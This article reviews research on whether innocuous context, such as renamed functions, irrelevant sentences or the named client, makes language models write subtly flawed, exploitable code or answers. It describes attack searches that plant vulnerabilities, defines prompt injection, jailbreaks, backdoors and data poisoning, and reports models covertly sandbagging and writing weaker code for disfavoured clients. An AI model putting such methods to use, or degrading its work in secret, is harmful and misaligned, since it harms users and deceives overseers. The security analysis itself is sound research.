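# Innocuous context that makes AI models produce subtly flawed work

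## What the claim is and what would prove it

In an experiment from *XOXO* by Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), OpenAI's GPT 4.1 had to write a function that stores text from users in the header of a web response. When the model's input contained the project's original code, its function rejected text with line breaks, which an attacker can use to forge part of the response. After the researchers renamed one unrelated function in that code, the model wrote a function that worked but didn't check for line breaks.

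A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to write and review software, summarise documents and draft professional advice. A model's *context* is all the text it receives with a request: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the product), files, retrieved documents, tool outputs and the earlier conversation. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) compares context to "working memory" and warns that irrelevant details in it can degrade performance. The security question is whether an attacker could use this weakness on purpose, by placing harmless-looking text where a model will read it. The model would then produce slightly flawed work, and the attacker could exploit the flaw while everyone else took it for an ordinary mistake.

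The renaming in the experiment was a *semantics-preserving change*, an edit to the code that didn't change what the program did.

### How context reaches a model

When a user types one line to a coding assistant, the model receives far more than that line. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a program that lets a model run commands and act on the results). Codex puts general instructions, tool definitions, a description of permissions, further instructions from several sources and a note of the working folder before the user's request. If the model issues a command to read a file, Codex runs it, adds the output to the input and queries the model again. Codex also sends the earlier conversation with every new message, and replaces it with a shorter version when it grows too long.

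Messages in this input have role labels that rank system text above developer text, and developer text above user text. File contents, however, come back as command output. In Bolin's example, that output contains only the file's text and an identifier for the command, with nothing to show who wrote the file.

Štorek and colleagues intercepted coding assistants' network traffic to see what they sent, and surveyed seven products, including GitHub Copilot and Cursor. All seven gathered code automatically, and six gathered it from files other than the one the developer was working in. None let developers view, limit or log what it gathered. Practice has since become more varied. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one that loads context files only from folders the user trusts, and another that scans each context file for signs of hidden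 instructions and blocks the whole file if it finds any. Neither precaution would catch a renamed function in a trusted project.

Much of the gathered text serves a purpose. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examined the files developers wrote for the Cursor assistant in 401 open-source projects and found project information, conventions, guidelines, directives to the model and examples. Other text is a *distractor*, meaning it does not help with the task. Automatic gathering tools cannot always filter out distractors, so some reach models unintentionally.

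### Why harmless text can change the output

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. If c is the context and y the output, the probability of the whole output is a product:

p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

The context c appears in every factor, including any part of it that is "only data". *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, makes the same point, that inside the model there is only ever a "next token".

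Suppose a model reaches a point where a safety check might begin, and gives a 52% probability to the token that starts the check and 48% to the token that skips it. Renaming a function elsewhere in the context shifts these probabilities to 49% and 51%. Coding assistants usually run at a low *temperature*, a setting that makes the model pick the likeliest token almost every time. Štorek and colleagues recovered values between 0 and 0.2. At temperature zero, the small shift makes the model skip the check instead of starting it, and the tokens that follow build on that choice.

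This makes the effect possible, but not necessarily useful. Most shifts in probability don't change which token is most likely, and nothing in the mechanism makes harm more likely than improvement.

### Four neighbouring problems

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in material a model reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. David C's example is a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve the application. Anyone who finds that text can see its purpose. Innocuous context contains no such instruction, so its purpose isn't obvious to a reader and a scanner has no instruction to match.

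The claim is about a user who asks for something legitimate and gets a worse version of it. In a *jailbreak*, by contrast, the person making the request is usually the attacker. For example, someone who wants help with a phishing website might present the request as a scene in a novel, hoping the model won't refuse.

Backdoors are harder to separate from the claim. A *backdoor* is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the context. The trigger can look innocent. For example, a model might generally write sound code but omit checks whenever a certain company's name appears. Backdoors differ from the claim because someone must first tamper with the model's training, for instance by *data poisoning*, which is planting material in the training data to change the model's later behaviour. A few hundred malicious documents can be enough, according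 to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* of February 2026. Štorek and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the input to models that other people had trained.

*Sandbagging* is performing below one's ability, either on purpose or because one was made to. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 would silently give weaker help with some work on advanced AI. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It withdrew the policy after researchers protested. In that case the developer intended the answers to be worse, but a model can also sandbag on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found no instances of this. That finding doesn't settle whether innocuous context can make a model produce subtly flawed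 work, because such a model may have no intention to underperform that monitoring could detect.

### Four tests

The claim is true only if, in the same case, the context is innocuous, the effect is reliable, the flaw is exploitable and the result is deniable. Many experiments establish one or two of these conditions.

Context is *innocuous* if it contains no instruction to do worse and has a plausible, ordinary reason to be there. The renamed function meets the first condition but meets the second less well, because its new name had nothing to do with what it did and a careful colleague might have asked about it. Harm from odd names is therefore weaker evidence for the claim than harm from names a programmer would choose.

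An effect is reliable if it keeps occurring when the attacker no longer controls the conditions. Low temperature helps the attacker because the same input gives nearly the same output each time. But the victim's files, wording or model version may differ from those the attacker practised on. Štorek and colleagues assume an attacker who can commit code to the project and rebuild the victim's setup locally, and they acknowledge that a change that works in one context may fail in another. The effect also has to persist despite the victim's precautions. One is *context stripping*, which removes or isolates parts of the context before the model does or judges the work. Another is an *ensemble check*, which compares several outputs or verdicts produced separately, so that one corrupted run does not determine the result.

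*XOXO* has two standards for a successful attack. An attack "injects a bug" if the code fails at least one test, and it "injects a vulnerability" if the code passes every functional test but fails at least one security test. Only the second standard bears directly on exploitability. It is also closer to a *subtle flaw*, an error in otherwise working output that a normal check is likely to miss. The missing line-break check fits this description well, since a reviewer who reads the function sees nothing wrong in any line. Outside programming, there is seldom a set of tests that can show whether a flaw is exploitable, so a researcher would have to explain who gains when, for example, a contract summary omits a deadline.

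*Deniability* means that neither the context nor the flaw proves intent, because both also occur without an attacker. With no attack, GPT 4.1 passed only 48% of the tasks in the security benchmark that Štorek and colleagues used, so a failure on one of them was unremarkable. Deniability is in some tension with reliability. If a piece of context produces the flaw nearly every time, an investigator can demonstrate the cause by running the task with and without it. That still wouldn't prove intent, and the probability that an attacker caused any given flaw is a separate calculation.

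### The measures

In an invented example, a company has a model write the same 1,000 functions twice, first with the ordinary project files and then with one file altered. In the first run 20 functions lack a necessary check, and in the second 50 do. The *baseline rate*, or how often the model produces the flaw without the context in question, is therefore 2%. With the altered file the rate is 5%, an increase of 3 percentage points, or 150% in relative terms. Both figures are correct, but the relative one sounds alarming even though the attacker has gained three flawed functions per hundred.

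The *attack success rate* is the share of originally correct outputs that an attack turns into wrong ones, within a stated number of tries. In the example, 980 functions were correct in the first run. Suppose 35 of these lack the check in the second run, while 5 of the 20 flawed functions gain it. The attack success rate is 35 out of 980, or 3.6%, which doesn't count the five repairs. The altered file may not have caused all 35 failures, because randomness in sampling can make a model answer the same input differently. Repeating the first run unchanged would show how many failures occur without the altered file.

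More tries can greatly increase the chance of at least one success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Over 392 tries, it becomes 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had 392 tries at each request and the other had one. They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, 50 times each at a high temperature. Without any jailbreak, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. The equivalent control for innocuous context would be ordinary context, sampled as many times as the suspect context.

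*XOXO* reports a 50% attack success rate against GPT 4.1 on the security benchmark, with an average of 4,144 queries to the model per attack. The 50% is how often a long search found some harmful renaming, not how often a renamed function causes harm.

However, real tries are rarely independent, so the formula can mislead in the other direction, as figures for prompt injection show. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives results from July for two 2026 models, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a model from November 2025. The last column below applies the formula to the single-try rate.

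| Model | One try | Number of tries | Reported success within those tries | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The reported figures are lower than the formula predicts in every row. This is probably because some targets give way quickly and others resist almost every try, so extra tries add less than they would if all targets were alike. A success rate for many tries therefore cannot be converted into a rate for one, and a study has to report both.

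The measured success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small open models with jailbreaks that translate a request into a language such as Zulu. The success rate was 96.0% when a program counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when another model judged the answers. Many of the "successes" on one model only translated the request back into English. Code tests are less prone to this problem, but they detect only the flaws their writers thought of.

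Testing many alterations and picking the one with the highest flaw rate can also make an ineffective alteration look effective. In the example of the company with the 2% baseline, suppose a researcher tries 200 alterations on 20 runs each, and none has any effect. There is still about a three in four chance that at least one alteration will show the flaw in 3 or more of its 20 runs, an apparent rate of 15% or higher. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites the general warning that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons, and picking the best result from many of them makes the comparison even less reliable. To correct for this, the researcher should keep the chosen alteration unchanged and test it again on fresh runs. At temperature zero, repeating the same input proves little because the output will be nearly identical, so the fresh runs have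 to use new tasks and new surrounding files, which an attacker would also face.

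## Experiments with irrelevant text

The simplest way to test whether harmless context damages a model's work is to add irrelevant text to a task with a known answer and count the mistakes. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell sharply. It recovered somewhat when they told the model to ignore irrelevant information, or sampled several solutions and took the most common answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built problems in which they could control the distractors exactly, and found that distractors made models choose wrong steps and also get the arithmetic wrong.

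These experiments measured accidental distraction. Other researchers searched for the sentences that do the most damage.

### CatAttack

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a reasoning model when added to any maths problem. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query because they write out long working before they answer, so the researchers searched on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. One model proposed additions to a problem, V3 answered it, and another model judged whether the answer was now wrong. The researchers then tried the results on a stronger related model, DeepSeek R1.

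V3 could solve 1,618 of the 2,000 problems. With up to 20 tries per problem, the search found alterations that made V3 answer 574 of them incorrectly, an attack success rate of 35%. R1 also got 114 of those 574 altered problems wrong, so about 20% of the attacks transferred. The researchers then checked R1's failures by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the original, and R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of those. If these proportions hold for all 114, R1 had about 55 genuine failures out of 1,618 problems.

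The researchers picked three additions from these failures that didn't depend on the problem: a piece of general financial advice, a question suggesting a wrong number, and "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives". They attached each one to 225 problems. The paper's summary reports that wrong answers became more than 300% more likely. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, as The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* also notes. That is a 200% increase, or about ten errors instead of three on 225 problems.

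The 4.5% also includes every problem that at least one of the three additions broke. The model therefore had three chances to fail each altered problem, while the baseline rate appears to come from a single run. The last column below shows the chance of at least one failure in three runs with nothing added, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Model | Baseline rate | Reported rate with any of three additions | Three plain runs, by the formula |
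|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs | 2.8% | 8.0% | 8.2% |

So three sentences with no effect could have produced almost the whole rise. Because mistakes cluster on hard problems, the true figures for the last column are probably lower, so there could still be a real effect. Added one at a time, the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, and the smaller model's by 1.94, 1.24 and 1.24, which suggests a modest effect. The summary claims "more than doubling" for the cat sentence, but none of these figures is above 2.0. If the columns follow the order the paper introduces the sentences in, the cat sentence had no effect on R1.

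For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, the main results cover only answer length. When irrelevant text was added, o1's answer became more than 1.5 times as long in 26.4% of cases, and o3-mini's did in 16.8%. Longer answers are slower and more expensive for the user, but length alone doesn't make them flawed.

### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, January 2026) tested models with the kinds of unhelpful text that real systems pick up. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, combines 11 datasets on searching documents, reasoning, alignment (for example, avoiding social bias) and using tools. Seven models did 2,766 tasks under four conditions: with nothing added, with random documents, with random conversations between other people and a chatbot, and with near-matches (passages that resemble the question but don't help to answer it). Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the near-matches for the reasoning and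 alignment tasks, and the researchers discarded any that changed the correct answer or gave it away.

Every model did worse on average in every noisy condition. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published averages are harmonic means, and the two right-hand columns give ordinary averages of the same 11 scores.

| Added text | Harmonic mean | Fall | Ordinary average | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
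| None | 77.8 | | 80.2 | |
| Random documents | 70.8 | 9.0% | 74.2 | 7.5% |
| Random conversations | 62.5 | 19.6% | 67.3 | 16.1% |
| Near-matches | 48.0 | 38.3% | 57.0 | 28.9% |

The harmonic mean of n scores is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A low score pulls the harmonic mean down much more than a high score pulls it up, because a low score has a large reciprocal. If a model scores 80 on two tests and then drops to 20 on one of them, its ordinary average falls from 80 to 50 (37.5%), but its harmonic mean falls from 80 to 32 (60%).

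The study's headline figure, a drop of "up to 80%", comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with near-matches. Its ordinary average fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. Most of the difference between the two drops comes from one test of retail customer service, on which the model scored 10.2 with nothing added and 0.8 with near-matches.

On many of the datasets, Lee and colleagues counted a question as right if any of eight tries was right. This raises the scores, whereas repeated tries have the opposite effect in CatAttack. A user normally sees one answer, so the scores don't measure how likely a single answer is to be wrong.

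Random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 90.0, and random conversations lowered it to 84.0. Lee and colleagues also argue that random text alone can make a model misaligned, and cite Gemini's fall to 60.5 on the same test, but their table lists that score under near-matches. It also lists their other example, DeepSeek R1's fall from 93.0 to 33.7, under near-matches. Random text lowered R1's score too, but by much less.

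The distinction matters for security because the random documents and conversations are clearly innocuous, while someone has to select or write a near-match for the task. Near-matches also had very uneven effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 4.5 points on competition mathematics (87.7 to 83.2), but 51 points on questions that require combining several documents (84.0 to 33.0). When models worked as agents with search tools and calculators, the tools improved results in the clean condition but worsened them in the noisy ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents accept what their tools return, and that a wrong idea from an early step carries into later ones.

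### Length without content

Any added text makes the context longer, so some of the damage might come from the length rather than the content. To separate the two effects, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between the information a model needed and the question about it. They used essays first, then blank space. Finally, on two small open models, they masked the filler so that the model couldn't process it and only the distance remained.

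Accuracy fell even when the filler tokens were masked. With 30,000 of them, Llama 3 8B lost 50 points on adding up three numbers from a list and 21 points on multiple-choice questions. The models could still retrieve the information. When the filler was essays, Llama could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

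Performance fell less for larger commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming and nothing on the additions. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. The study's results for Claude are hard to use because the table prints identical rows for two unrelated tasks.

In a test from June 2026, by contrast, length had little effect. *QMFOL* (2026) gave models logic puzzles with up to 20 irrelevant rules, which lowered their scores. To check whether the added length caused the drop, the researchers lengthened the puzzles for one model, Qwen3-32B, without adding the distracting rules. It scored 75.69%, against 76.74% on the original puzzles, so in this case the content of the rules caused nearly all of the drop. The two results are compatible, since 20 rules make a far shorter text than 30,000 tokens. Content probably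 matters more in short contexts, and length starts to matter in very long ones, at least for small models.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

By mid-2026, irrelevant text barely changed the best models' average scores, but Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found in *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026) that it still changed individual answers. They took up to 500 questions per dataset and asked each one 20 times on its own and 20 times after about 10,000 tokens of invented, meaningless words. They turned reasoning off, or used the lowest setting if a model didn't allow that.

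If Δᵢ is the change in the chance of a right answer to question i, the usual measure is the average of all the Δᵢ, in which gains cancel losses. Zhang and colleagues added two others. *Instability* is the average of |Δᵢ|, which ignores the direction of the change. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average fall among the tenth of questions with the largest falls. That tenth would show a fall by chance even if the added words had no effect, so the researchers estimated the chance fall from the runs without the added words and subtracted it. Their results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, are below in percentage points.

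| Model | Average change | Instability | Fall in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's average accuracy hardly changed, but on the worst tenth of the questions its chance of answering correctly fell by about 16 percentage points. Gains on other questions slightly outweighed the losses. Nobody would have a reason to put meaningless words in a file, so they are not innocuous context. But GPT 5.4's answers also changed when the researchers instead used random web pages or earlier conversation turns in which the model had answered other questions. The earlier turns caused the most instability, and they are a normal part of a context.

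This fits the account of next-token probabilities, in which an irrelevant change matters only when two continuations are nearly tied. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) measured the shift directly in small models and found that, in all but one, irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score from which the model computes the probability of the correct next token. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that answers changed more on questions the model already answered inconsistently, although the correlation was modest (0.21).

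In other tests from 2026, stronger models also usually resisted distractors, with exceptions. In *QMFOL*, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy to the 20 irrelevant rules than most other models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) tested open models on short deductions with up to 128 irrelevant rules added. Several, including Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 27B, still got everything right with 128, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64.

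None of these studies added irrelevant text to tasks for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (September 2026) cites scores on a test of reasoning over long documents: 88.7% for Kimi K3 and 85.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. These scores don't show how much the irrelevant parts of the documents reduced accuracy, because measuring that requires asking the same questions without them. The paper also notes that Anthropic stopped publishing several of its long-context results with Claude Opus 4.8. Average effects are probably smaller on the newest models, but they were already small on GPT 5.5, even though the changes to individual answers were not small.

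### Whether more reasoning helps

Lee and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes models worse when the context is noisy. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, they found that most attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded less often as the models reasoned more, with the success rate approaching zero in many cases.

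Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and kept the task the same, while Lee and colleagues set reasoning effort to high wherever a model allowed it and sorted the questions by how closely the added text resembled them. When the resemblance was closer, models wrote more reasoning and gave fewer right answers. The resemblance could have caused both. If so, the long reasoning is a symptom of confusion, and cutting it short wouldn't help.

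OpenAI's mathematical tasks and NoisyBench also define failure differently. In OpenAI's tasks, the attacker wrote in a marked passage that the model was told to ignore, and tried to make the model give a specific wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one. If the model gave a different wrong answer, the attack was counted as unsuccessful. NoisyBench counts any wrong answer as a failure of the model, and its tasks don't mark which text is useless. A model could therefore get better at resisting an attacker's chosen answer and still make more mistakes of other kinds. The two findings don't conflict, but neither shows how extra reasoning affects a model reading ordinary irrelevant text.

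Zhang and colleagues tested that more directly by raising the reasoning effort on the same questions. Giving GPT 5.4 a little reasoning instead of none sharply reduced both its instability and its fall in the worst tenth. Going from medium to high effort didn't reduce that fall any further for GPT 5.4 or GPT 5.5. GPT 4.1 isn't a reasoning model, but when they asked it to work step by step, its fall in the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

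Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar found a similar limit in *†DAGGER* (January 2026), using maths problems in Bangla. Their distractors were facts that fit the story, such as how many apples a different person had, or a purchase someone planned and then cancelled. Small standard models lost up to 41 points, while small reasoning models lost 14 to 20 and used about five times as many tokens.

Extra reasoning is less dependable when the added text is false as well as unhelpful. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (June 2026) added misleading statements to medical questions. With more reasoning, the attack success rate fell from 39.6% to 36.1% on GPT 5.4, but rose from 61.7% to 65.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Reasoning also doesn't protect against every kind of harmless change to the text. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt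 LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), simulated typing errors hurt GPT 5.4 more with reasoning on than off. It seems that some reasoning removes much of the instability caused by irrelevant text, but that even a lot of reasoning doesn't remove the rest.

### Whether an attacker could choose the error

An attacker needs a particular kind of mistake in a particular piece of work, and irrelevant text gives very little control over either. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the same meaningless words improved some answers and made others worse, and a model's uncertainty about a question didn't predict which would happen. The errors on one model also didn't help predict those on another. The correlation between models' changes on MMLU-Pro was 0.00, and the worst-affected questions for any two models overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance.

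An attacker who knew which model the victim used would do a little better. For GPT 5.4, different kinds of irrelevant text disturbed somewhat similar sets of questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. But the effects of adding 10 tokens and adding 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08, so an attacker who practised with short files could not count on the same result in a victim's long ones.

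Of the additions in CatAttack, the question suggesting a wrong number came closest to determining which answer the model gave. R1 correctly answered 61 to a triangle problem, but after the researchers added a question that suggested 175, it ran into contradictions and settled on 175. In the paper's other example with the same suggestion, however, DeepSeek V3 changed its answer from 171.43 to 160 rather than 175. More importantly, text that proposes an answer is relevant to the problem, and anyone who finds it can see how it might have misled the model. The misleading medical statements succeeded far more often than any irrelevant sentence in CatAttack, but they have the same weakness as evidence for the claim. In these studies, a reader could guess the effect of the text that steered the model towards a specific error.

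Irrelevant text meets the deniability condition better than it meets the others. GPT 5.4 already got 19% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong without irrelevant text. When the text was added, about 62% of the new errors that Zhang and colleagues classified were calculation mistakes. Nobody could tell from such a mistake that the added text had caused it.

The evidence that these errors can be exploited is much weaker, because most of the tests only record whether an answer was right, and nobody benefits from a wrong exam answer. The programming task used by Du and colleagues is closer to real work, but a program counts as wrong only if it fails its tests, and routine checks catch that kind of error. None of the studies counted programs that passed their tests but contained a security hole, or reports that were correct except for one serious omission.

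An attacker who wants more flawed outputs, and doesn't care which ones, would need text that lowers a model's average score. GPT 5.5's average moved by no more than 0.9 points in either direction on any of the four datasets, so the attacker would gain almost nothing. Weaker models such as Mistral Large 3, which lost 3.6 points on MMLU-Pro, would make some additional errors, but the attacker would still have to find them among the ordinary ones and hope that one was useful.

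## Experiments that vary who the work is for

Irrelevant sentences improve some answers and worsen others, so they are of little use to an attacker. A detail about the client might shift answers consistently in one direction, because models learn associations with people and places during training. It is also more innocuous than an irrelevant fact about cats, since companies ordinarily have reason to tell a coding assistant who the software is for. Several research groups have kept a task the same and changed only the client or the user.

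### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which describes a test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt had one sentence saying that the model generated code. The researchers extended this sentence with a type of client (a bank, a hospital, a named American company), a geopolitical detail (based in Taiwan, run by Uyghurs), or both. They used 121 versions of the sentence, including the plain one, and ran every task five times under each version, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They ran the downloadable model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results.

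A second model then scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With no client named, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". Rounding can explain only part of the difference, because a baseline of 18.5% would still give an increase of 47%.

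It isn't certain that the two rates count the same thing. CrowdStrike describes the 19% as "vulnerable code" and the 27.2% as code with "severe vulnerabilities", and gives no cut-off score for either. It probably used one cut-off, since it compares the rates directly. But its check on the judge raises a doubt. A person scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and the judge's verdicts on which were vulnerable had an accuracy of 91% and an F1 score of 0.89. The F1 score is

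F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of vulnerable programs the judge caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. An accuracy of 91% on 85 programs means 8 errors, so FP + FN = 8, and an F1 of 0.89 then requires TP to be at least 31. At least 36% of the sample was therefore vulnerable, nearly twice R1's baseline rate. Perhaps the sample included answers from weaker models, or perhaps "vulnerable" had a lower cut-off in this check than in the main results.

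The judge's error rate, eight in 85, is slightly higher than the 8.2-point effect it had to detect. If the errors fell equally on both groups of programs, they would make a real difference harder to see rather than create a false one. But a program written for a client in Tibet may mention Tibet in its comments, which could sway the judge, and CrowdStrike doesn't say that it removed such clues before the judge read the code.

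### How much of the increase is due to Tibet

The 27.2% version changed both the type of system and its location. Other figures from the same work allow a closer comparison. The Washington Post had reported them in September 2025, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reproduces them.

| Client in the system prompt | Vulnerable code | Above the plain prompt |
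|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | 3.8 points |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | 8.2 points |
| Industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% | 23.1 points |

Nearly half of the 8.2 points came from the control system. Tibet added the other 4.4.

Each version of the prompt produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs and 22.8% is 57. If the location had no effect and the answers were independent, a gap of 11 or more programs would still appear about one time in four. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 27.2% and the plain prompt's rate in only about 3% of comparisons. However, CrowdStrike had 120 altered prompts to compare with the plain one, so we would expect three or four gaps that large by chance alone.

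CrowdStrike's broader finding, that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) led to significantly less secure code, could be much stronger than this example. The number 121 fits its list of details if 13 named organisations appeared alone and the other 12 client settings appeared with each of 9 geopolitical settings, counting "none" as a setting in both cases. About 3,000 answers would then come from prompts that mentioned Tibet, enough to detect an increase of three points. But CrowdStrike didn't publish the averages for these terms or the statistical test, and doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. For this reason, Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected cherry-picking and assumed that the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Tibet in other settings were lower than the one the company chose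 to publish.

CrowdStrike sells security products and competes with other vendors for attention, so it has a reason to lead with its most striking number. The number may still be right, but this incentive makes the numbers it left out more important. CrowdStrike also tested two Western models and published their baseline rates but not their rates with each client, so readers can't tell how much an unusual client affects a model with no Chinese political training.

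The highest rate in the table, 42.1% for Islamic State, is hard to interpret because R1 refused many requests. It refused 61% of those for Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike probably left refusals out of the rate, since a rate based on all 250 answers would be a multiple of 0.4%. If R1 refused 61% of the control-system requests, about 98 programs remained, of which about 41 were vulnerable. Islamic State would then have received fewer vulnerable programs than a client with no group named, because it received fewer programs overall. The tasks R1 agreed to do may also differ from the ones it refused. The Tibet result doesn't have this problem, since R1 didn't refuse outright to work for any region.

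CrowdStrike's two worked examples are more dramatic than its average results. For a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote payment code with passwords and keys written directly into the program, and told the user that it followed PayPal's best practices. The code wasn't valid PHP, so it wouldn't have run. In the other example, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community centre with a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in. The researchers repeated this request and found severe flaws every time, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones. This is the closest the study comes to showing a reliable effect on working software. However, the researchers wrote the request after learning which words had an effect, and included many of them.

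### Tests on newer models

In May 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy that works for the US government, tested whether newer models behaved the same way. It ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models (DeepSeek V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The models wrote, checked or modified code for several kinds of user, including developers working for Chinese and American government agencies. *What's in America's Code* (Booz Allen, 2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and one produced 130% more vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such change.

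This extends CrowdStrike's result to models from 2026 and to a far more common kind of client. Each comparison rests on less evidence, though, because the roughly 560 trials per model were divided among different tasks and users. The 130% figure also counts vulnerabilities, whereas CrowdStrike counted vulnerable programs, so a few programs with many vulnerabilities could account for much of it. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only American model tested, so the results can't establish whether it was more consistent because of its political training or because it was better at programming.

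Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports a narrower test with a better measure. Luria's company, Hirundo, had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. Only the description of the customer changed. Hirundo then attacked each running service with ready-made exploits instead of asking a model to judge the code. Services for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, a flaw that exposed all the stored secrets to anyone with an account was 28% more common. Even with an instruction to write secure code, the US contractor's services were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's.

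A working exploit is direct evidence that a service can be hacked, unlike CrowdStrike's scores. But these figures are relative and come from one task, with 190 services per customer in the main comparison. In a sample of that size, a 19% increase would be statistically significant by the usual test only if more than about half of the Chinese contractor's services were hackable. Hirundo also counted every service that ran and let users log in, because most of what this small model writes would fail the benchmark's full check of whether the service works. Many of the vulnerable services therefore had other faults that ordinary testing would catch, so they aren't examples of subtle flaws.

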